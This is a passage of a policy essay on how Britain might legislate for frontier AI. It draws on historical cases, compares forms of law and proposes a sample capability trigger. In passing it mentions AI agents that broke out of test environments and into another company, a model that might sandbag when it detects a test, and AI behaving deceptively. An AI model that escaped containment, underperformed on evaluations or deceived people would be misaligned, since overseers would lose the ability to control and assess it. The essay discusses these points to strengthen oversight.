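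That is fast learning for a legislature. But the evidence that prompted it seems to have come mostly from companies' voluntary disclosures and from outside investigators whom OpenAI had let in, since the official reporting channel did not cover the main incidents. The existing statute did help by giving officials a specific definition to compare with a real event. They could see that the definition was too narrow and propose a wider one, whereas Britain had no definition to correct.

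On the evidence so far, SB 53 has not raised the chance of learning the truth by anywhere near the 60 percentage points in the worked example. The fault lies in its thresholds and its secrecy. A wider duty, with some results made public, might do much better, and it would probably still add little to developers' work because they already investigate serious incidents for their own reasons.

### Recombinant DNA after 1975

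Waiting has sometimes worked well. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or a new disease. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

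The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required others to use special laboratories, or weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none became law.

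Meanwhile scientists tested the fears. In one experiment NIH researchers put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Working in a maximum-security laboratory, they fed the bacteria to mice or injected mice with them. The living bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the purified recombinant DNA did, but much less readily than the virus. Other studies suggested that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become a cause of epidemics. NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only simple precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin from genetically modified bacteria. If Congress had passed a strict statute in 1977, the statute might have delayed that approval, and Congress might have been slow to repeal it once the fears had faded.

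Waiting was productive in this case for several reasons. The main questions were narrow enough to answer by experiment, such as whether a particular strain could survive in the gut or infect an animal. NIH paid for research to answer them, and had a committee that met regularly to revise the rules based on the results. The strictest precautions applied at the start, so little harm was likely during the wait. In the worked example's terms, the chance of learning the truth was high and the share of harm that fell during the wait was low.

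The guidelines were also only partly voluntary, because a university that ignored them could lose its NIH funding. Companies had no such obligation, though they generally said they would comply, and the bills in Congress gave them a reason to. Private investors pay for most frontier AI research, so no government can enforce a guideline by withdrawing a developer's grant.

The technology also changed slowly enough for scientists to study it. When the 1979 results came out, laboratories were still using the strain of *E. coli* that had been tested. Developers replace AI models much faster, and a model, unlike a bacterium, may behave better because it is being tested.

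Some historians are more critical of the episode. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists had defined the danger narrowly, leaving out deliberate misuse, and that commercial competition helped loosen the rules. She may be right about the motives, but decades of routine cloning experiments have not borne out the original fear of accidental epidemics.

This case also helps to correct a bias in comparisons between AI and other industries. People hold inquiries into failures, so the collapse of Bear Stearns and the spread of unregulated derivatives produced thousands of pages of official evidence, while a technology that governments sensibly left alone produces very little. Suppose governments wait on 40 new technologies and 10 go badly. A researcher who relies on official inquiries may study only those 10 and conclude that waiting always fails, when it failed a quarter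 of the time.

Adding recombinant DNA, a famous success, does not remove the bias, because people remember it for having gone well. A good outcome also does not prove that anyone learned anything. Britain's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials collected only eleven reports, and if no disaster followed, officials may have been lucky. A fair study would start with the new technologies that worried governments in some past year, before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each one, it would record what officials said they needed to know, whether they paid anyone to find out, and whether the answer changed what they did.

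## Choosing the form of law and writing the trigger in advance

Before passing a new law on frontier AI, a government should check what existing law covers. If it finds a gap, it has to choose among kinds of law that take very different amounts of evidence to justify.

### What existing British law reaches

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. One way to check such a list is to take a specific event and ask which official could have acted, under which statute, against which company and at what stage.

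Suppose in July OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Manchester instead of Hugging Face. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, but prosecutors must show that a person intended it and knew it was unauthorised, which would be difficult if the agents had acted without instructions. The victim could sue for negligence, and might have to tell the data protection regulator if the agents had reached personal data. All of this would happen after the break-in. No British official could have insisted on inspecting OpenAI's test environment beforehand, or required the company to report that agents had been breaking out since May.

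Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers for this kind of analysis on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

The table below compares the ten gaps with current British law.

| Gap the committee listed | What existing law does | What is missing |
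|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Nothing specific to frontier AI | A decision, which ministers could publish without a statute |
| Statutory access to models | Some regulators can demand information from companies they oversee | A right for AISI to test models before release |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Consumer law forbids misleading claims | A duty on anyone to check them |
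| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Very little | A duty on developers, most of whom train their models abroad |
| Safety evidence before release | Some uses need it, such as medical devices | A requirement for general-purpose models |
| Incident reporting | Covers personal data breaches and serious disruption to essential services | Near misses inside a developer |
| Power to stop deployment | Regulators can stop particular unlawful uses | Power over the model itself |
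| Safeguards for irreversible release | Very little | A check before a developer publishes a model's weights |
| Liability and redress | Negligence, contract and product liability, which may not cover software sold on its own | A clear rule on who pays |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects workers who report crimes or dangers to health and safety | A specialist body to report to, and certainty that a speculative danger counts |

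Existing law covers part of most of these gaps, but it is weakest on what developers do before release. There is also evidence that the lack of statutory access has had practical effects. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports a 2024 finding by MPs that the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been unable to test some developers' models before release. A July 2026 report, covered by MLex, found that AISI was also disconnected from regulatory action, leaving a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

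Ministers reply that existing regulators know their sectors and can deal with AI there. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) accepted much of this, since many risks depend on how a business uses a model. But it found that regulators were short of money, powers and expertise. The government had given them £10 million to build their AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. Some fields, such as educational technology, had no regulator at all.

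Even a well-established regulator may be slow to act. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about AI in finance, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is not necessarily evidence of a gap in the law, since these bodies may lack staff or will rather than legal power.

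In the Lords debate of June 2026, one peer proposed as a compromise a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted it passed quickly, so that Parliament would not still be discussing it in seven years. Such an Act would help with AI in banks and hospitals, but it would do little about training, containment or the publication of weights, because no existing regulator oversees those activities.

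### Seven forms of law and the evidence each needs

The table ranks seven forms of law by how much evidence they need, from least to most. Laws that cost less generally need less evidence. So do laws that are easy to undo, because a mistake does not last.

| Form | Evidence it needs | Main cost | How easily undone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Officials lack information that companies have | Staff time | Easily | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 (reporting) and California's SB 53 (both) |
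| Statutory access for testers | Voluntary access is incomplete or could stop | Staff time, some delay, a risk of leaks | Easily | Senator Warner's blocked bill |
| Duty to follow one's own safety framework | Companies drop or break useful promises | Little new work, but vaguer promises | Easily | California's SB 53 |
| Independent audit | Companies' own checks miss failures, and competent auditors exist | Fees, staff time, exposure of secrets | Fairly easily, though auditors will defend it | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
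| Power to halt release | Some models would cause severe harm, and officials can tell which | Delay, and safe models stopped by mistake | A halt is easy to lift, but the lost time is gone | The EU AI Act, under which the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Licensing | Many new models could be too dangerous, and tests can separate safe from unsafe | Delay for every model, and a barrier to new companies | With difficulty, because licence-holders benefit from it | The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 |
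| Prohibition | No available safeguard is adequate, and the ban is enforceable | All the benefits of the banned system | Easily on paper, but expertise may have moved abroad | The ban on superintelligence that a public statement called for in October 2025 |

The ranking is approximate, since a badly designed audit could cost more than a halting power that nobody uses. Signatories of the 2025 statement would also dispute where prohibition ranks. They wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. That makes sense if the possible loss is large enough, but a government would still need evidence that it could enforce the ban.

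Helen Toner and Timothy Fist reached a similar order after running workshops for two American research centres in 2023. They thought legislation could already require a register of large models and reports to government on their training and test results, and that rules on protecting models from theft were nearly ready. They considered licensing and compulsory tests premature because officials lacked expertise and nobody had agreed on a set of tests. They suggested first requiring developers to report the tests they already ran, and turning the useful ones into rules later. Microsoft and OpenAI staff advised the workshops, and Toner was then on OpenAI's board, so not everyone involved was independent of AI developers.

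Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks costs little, but fines for broken promises give them a reason to promise less. California already requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, but a legislature that wants the promises to stay ambitious must eventually set minimum standards.

These standards can be broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or specific rules, such as a named test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outsiders closely watch how companies apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. This assumes regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. If they lack the capacity to judge those practices, a simple rule is safer, because a company can claim to satisfy almost any principle.

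### Costs and objections

The usual objection to regulation is its cost, but there are few good estimates for frontier AI. The European Commission's assessment of its 2021 proposal put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. These figures are for products such as recruitment software, not frontier models.

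Much of the cost of compliance is fixed for frontier developers. Suppose compliance takes 50 staff at $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.2% for one with $10 billion. A law could therefore entrench the largest companies even if it applied the same rules to every company.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence of this. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that after it took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the weeks after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but the findings are still a serious warning.

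The GDPR applied to businesses of every size, but a frontier law can exempt small ones, as the Tony Blair Institute recommended. However, a small company may build a dangerous model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that DeepSeek reported a training cost of only $5.576 million for a model that rivalled leading American ones. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it is about one-eighteenth of the $100 million threshold in California's SB 1047, so an exemption based on training cost would have applied to the model. It is better to base exemptions on what a company's models can do, even though capability is harder to measure.

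Companies will also try to influence where the line falls. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that developers of open models, which anyone can download, and developers of closed models were each seeking rules that favoured them. A closed-model developer that calls for strict controls on open models may be right about the danger, but those controls would also remove some of its competitors.

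Open models are the most difficult case. The Tony Blair Institute thought their effect so far had been positive and that restricting them would require strong evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that they are easy for companies to adopt and hard to control once released. A rule based on new capabilities is compatible with both points. Holding back a model achieves little if existing open models already have the same dangerous abilities. A short delay for testing is worth more when a model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability, because nobody can withdraw it after release.

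Opponents also argue that regulation would help China overtake the United States. How much it would help depends heavily on the form of law. If American developers were six months ahead, a 45-day wait before each release would take up a quarter of that lead in public products. The loss would be smaller if testing ran alongside the developer's own checks, and the company could keep developing its next model during the wait. The objection is strong against a long licensing process, which could use up the whole lead, but weak against a reporting duty, which would take almost no time. China also has binding rules of its own. Since August 2023, it has required a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence public opinion.

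The argument about growth rests on larger numbers. OECD estimates, which the committee converted into pounds, suggest that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's annual output each year for a decade. On that top estimate, a law that delayed the whole process by a month would leave annual output about £3 billion lower than otherwise. No serious frontier proposal would do that, because businesses could keep adopting the models already on sale. The committee used the same estimates in its case for regulation. In the June debate a peer called the choice between regulation and innovation a falsehood, and cited British telecoms, where in his view regulation had enabled an industry to grow (Parallel Parliament). One success does not settle whether AI regulation would slow growth, but it is a fair reply to the claim that all regulation stops growth.

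Rules can also go out of date. Parliament can reduce this problem by putting broad duties in the Act and letting a regulator update the thresholds. This gives companies less certainty and officials more discretion, which is another reason to make the regulator publish its reasons.

### What a usable trigger contains

A government that is not ready to pass one of the costlier laws can state in advance what would change its mind. A usable trigger has six parts:

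1. a quantity that someone can measure;
2. a threshold for that quantity;
3. a measurer who does not gain from the answer;
4. a date for each measurement;
5. a consequence that follows without a new decision;
6. a review date or a sunset clause, under which the arrangement expires unless the legislature renews it.

In 2023 guidance quoted by Pistillo, the British government recommended that AI companies set thresholds precise enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed them. A few months later, the government published its own five conditions for legislating, none of which met that standard.

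### The car makers' promise of 1998

In 1998 the European car industry promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. European makers had averaged 185 in 1995. The EU wanted 120 by 2010, according to CORDIS's *Reduced carbon dioxide emissions from cars*. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009.

This agreement had the first four parts of a good trigger. The European Commission noted that the objective was clearly quantified and relied on the EU's official test procedure. Governments collected the figures when owners registered new cars, so the industry did not measure its own progress. The agreement also set a fixed deadline.

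The interim check was weak, however. The agreement gave an estimated range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, which the European Commission described as indicative. Steady cuts from 185 grams in 1995 to the 140 required in 2008 would have reached about 157 by 2003. European makers reached about 163 that year, which was better than the range but about 6 grams short of that pace. They then had five years to cut another 23 grams, after cutting 22 in the previous eight.

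It was an open secret that carmakers would probably miss the target. In Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*, an unnamed Commission official predicted that they would end up at 145 to 148 grams, and said it was "politically incorrect" to say so. The actual average for new cars in 2008 was higher, at about 154 grams, so the industry had delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut.

The Commission had said it would turn to legislation if the industry fell short, but it could choose when. The European Parliament asked for a legal framework in December 1999 (European Parliament, *Air pollution*, 1999), but the Commission proposed a law only in December 2007. It explained that the EU would not meet its goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures (European Commission (2007)). *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes the broken promise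 as the inspiration for the law and says the failure was already clear by 2006.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a binding average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, enforced with fines. It began to apply in 2012 and covered every new car from 2015, 17 years after the carmakers' voluntary promise. By 2013 the official average was already below 130 grams. The Commission reported on progress in 2010 under the law's review clause (European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2010)).

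The official average was a poor guide to emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015, partly because manufacturers exploited loopholes in the test. On those figures, official emissions fell by about 30% and real ones by less than 10%. The voluntary agreement had also encouraged a shift to diesel, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre but usually more of other pollutants. A trigger for AI would face the same problem, because companies would improve whatever the official test measured.

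### The fallback in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a different kind of fallback. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If the code could not be finished by 2 August, or if the EU's AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead.

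The Commission published the code late, on 10 July 2025, and confirmed that it was adequate on 1 August, one day before the fallback date. Most leading developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The threat of imposed rules may have helped get the code finished, but companies also wanted guidance on duties that were about to apply.

As a trigger, the clause had a firm date but two weaknesses. The Commission judged whether the code was adequate, and because it had organised the drafting, it had a reason to approve the result. If the code failed, the Act allowed the Commission to impose rules but did not require it to. The clause still worked tolerably well because the underlying duties began on 2 August whether or not there was a code. A company that delayed the code to avoid regulation would still have had to comply, with less certainty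 about how. Britain has no such duties in law, so if a code failed there, companies would have no underlying duties to meet.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of AI safety frameworks with METR in 2023, describes a more general method in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not in place.

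In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

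The method appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than testing. Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to write rules based on such commitments within about two years, once companies had shown which ones were practical. He also acknowledged that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents.

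By February 2026 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, where he led the revision that dropped the company's implied promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's promise to make it very hard to trick its models into helping with weapons had worked well, getting many departments to cooperate on a difficult but achievable goal. The promises for more capable models would have required protection against state-backed hackers, which he thought was impossible within about two years without something close to a pause.

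He had also expected tests to show a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. Instead, Anthropic entered what he calls a "grey zone", in which it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low but had no compelling evidence that it was high. Anthropic was still in that zone more than nine months after adopting stronger protections in May 2025.

A government that wrote if-then commitments into law could bind every company that sells in its market, so a careful developer need not fall behind its domestic rivals by keeping its commitments. Foreign rivals are harder to bind. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests making the commitments international, though one reader objected that this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that global guardrails led by Britain would need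 the United States and China on board.

Even under a law, there would still be a grey zone of models that cannot be shown to be either low-risk or dangerous. A trigger that requires proof of high risk may take effect years too late, while one that requires only the absence of proof of safety might take effect immediately. A government could make audits compulsory when a developer cannot show that its model is low-risk, and order a halt only when there is positive evidence of danger.

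Governments would also feel pressure not to admit that a model had crossed the line, since ministers would then have to halt a popular product. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done several things that people in 2020 might have listed as reasons to pause, such as behaving deceptively, and that companies did not pause. Such a list is easy to write with hindsight, but people do tend to get used to each new capability and move the threshold. Writing the threshold down makes it harder to move unnoticed.

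### A sample trigger for Britain

Suppose Parliament passes an Act in 2027 that immediately requires incident reports and gives AISI access to models. The same Act contains rules on audits and a power to halt sales, but these stay dormant until the following conditions are met:

1. Twice a year, AISI has the most capable model that each frontier developer sells in Britain attack 20 test networks with human defenders. Experts try to get round the model's safeguards, as a criminal would.
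2. A model crosses the threshold if it takes full control of at least five of the 20 networks, and does so again on 20 new networks within 60 days.
3. AISI runs the first round, and a separate body that Parliament appoints runs the second. Both publish their results.
4. The first round takes place by March 2028. If a developer refuses access, its model counts as having crossed the threshold.
5. Thirty days after a confirmed result, every frontier developer must have independent audits, and a regulator gains the power to halt sales of a model that has crossed the threshold. Ministers cannot postpone this, but both Houses of Parliament can vote to stop it.
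6. The dormant rules expire at the end of 2030 unless Parliament renews them.

Five networks is a judgement, and Parliament might prefer another number. The test measures both what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and it addresses the main doubt about Mythos, which was whether it could beat a defended target. Because the rules would already be law, Britain would avoid most of the years that usually pass between deciding to regulate and imposing a legal duty.

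A developer could game this trigger by releasing its strongest model just after a test round, so AISI should choose the dates at random. A company could also split its products between subsidiaries to escape the definition of a frontier developer. Toner and Fist cite a similar trick in American banking, where customers break up large payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A model that detected the test might underperform without being instructed to. A company might also keep its most capable models for internal use, which this trigger would not cover, though the Act's reporting duty could.

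Officials could make the threshold harder to reach without changing the number. If AISI hired much better defenders for the test, models would fail more often and the danger would seem to have fallen. The defenders should therefore resemble the security team of an ordinary hospital or council, and AISI should publish the rules before each round. But if ordinary defenders improve, the test should become harder for models, because the danger has actually fallen.

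Chance could also set off the trigger. A model with a true success rate of only 10% would still take five or more of 20 networks about 4% of the time. If five developers each went through six rounds of testing, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 73%. Requiring a second round to confirm the result cuts this to about 5%, but makes the trigger more likely to miss a dangerous model. A model with a true success rate of 30% would be confirmed as dangerous only 58% of the time in any one round of testing, compared with 76% without the second round.

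Other false alarms would have systematic causes. The designs of the networks might leak, so that a model had seen the answers in training, or a technician might leave a security hole that no real hospital would. Using new networks in the second round guards against most such mistakes. The rule on refusing access could also cause a false alarm. In September 2026, developers withheld new models from AISI because their own government, through the White House, asked them to, not to hide a danger. The Act could give a developer in that position 60 extra days before its refusal counts.

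If criminals shut down a port and newspapers blamed AI, ministers would face pressure to act at once, even if investigators later traced the attack to a stolen password. Headlines would not set off this trigger, which is an advantage in that case. But because the trigger depends on a test that measures only hacking, it would also miss a real biological danger. The Act should therefore let Parliament bring the dormant rules into force at any time, so that a minister cannot cite a reassuring hacking result to ignore evidence about weapons.
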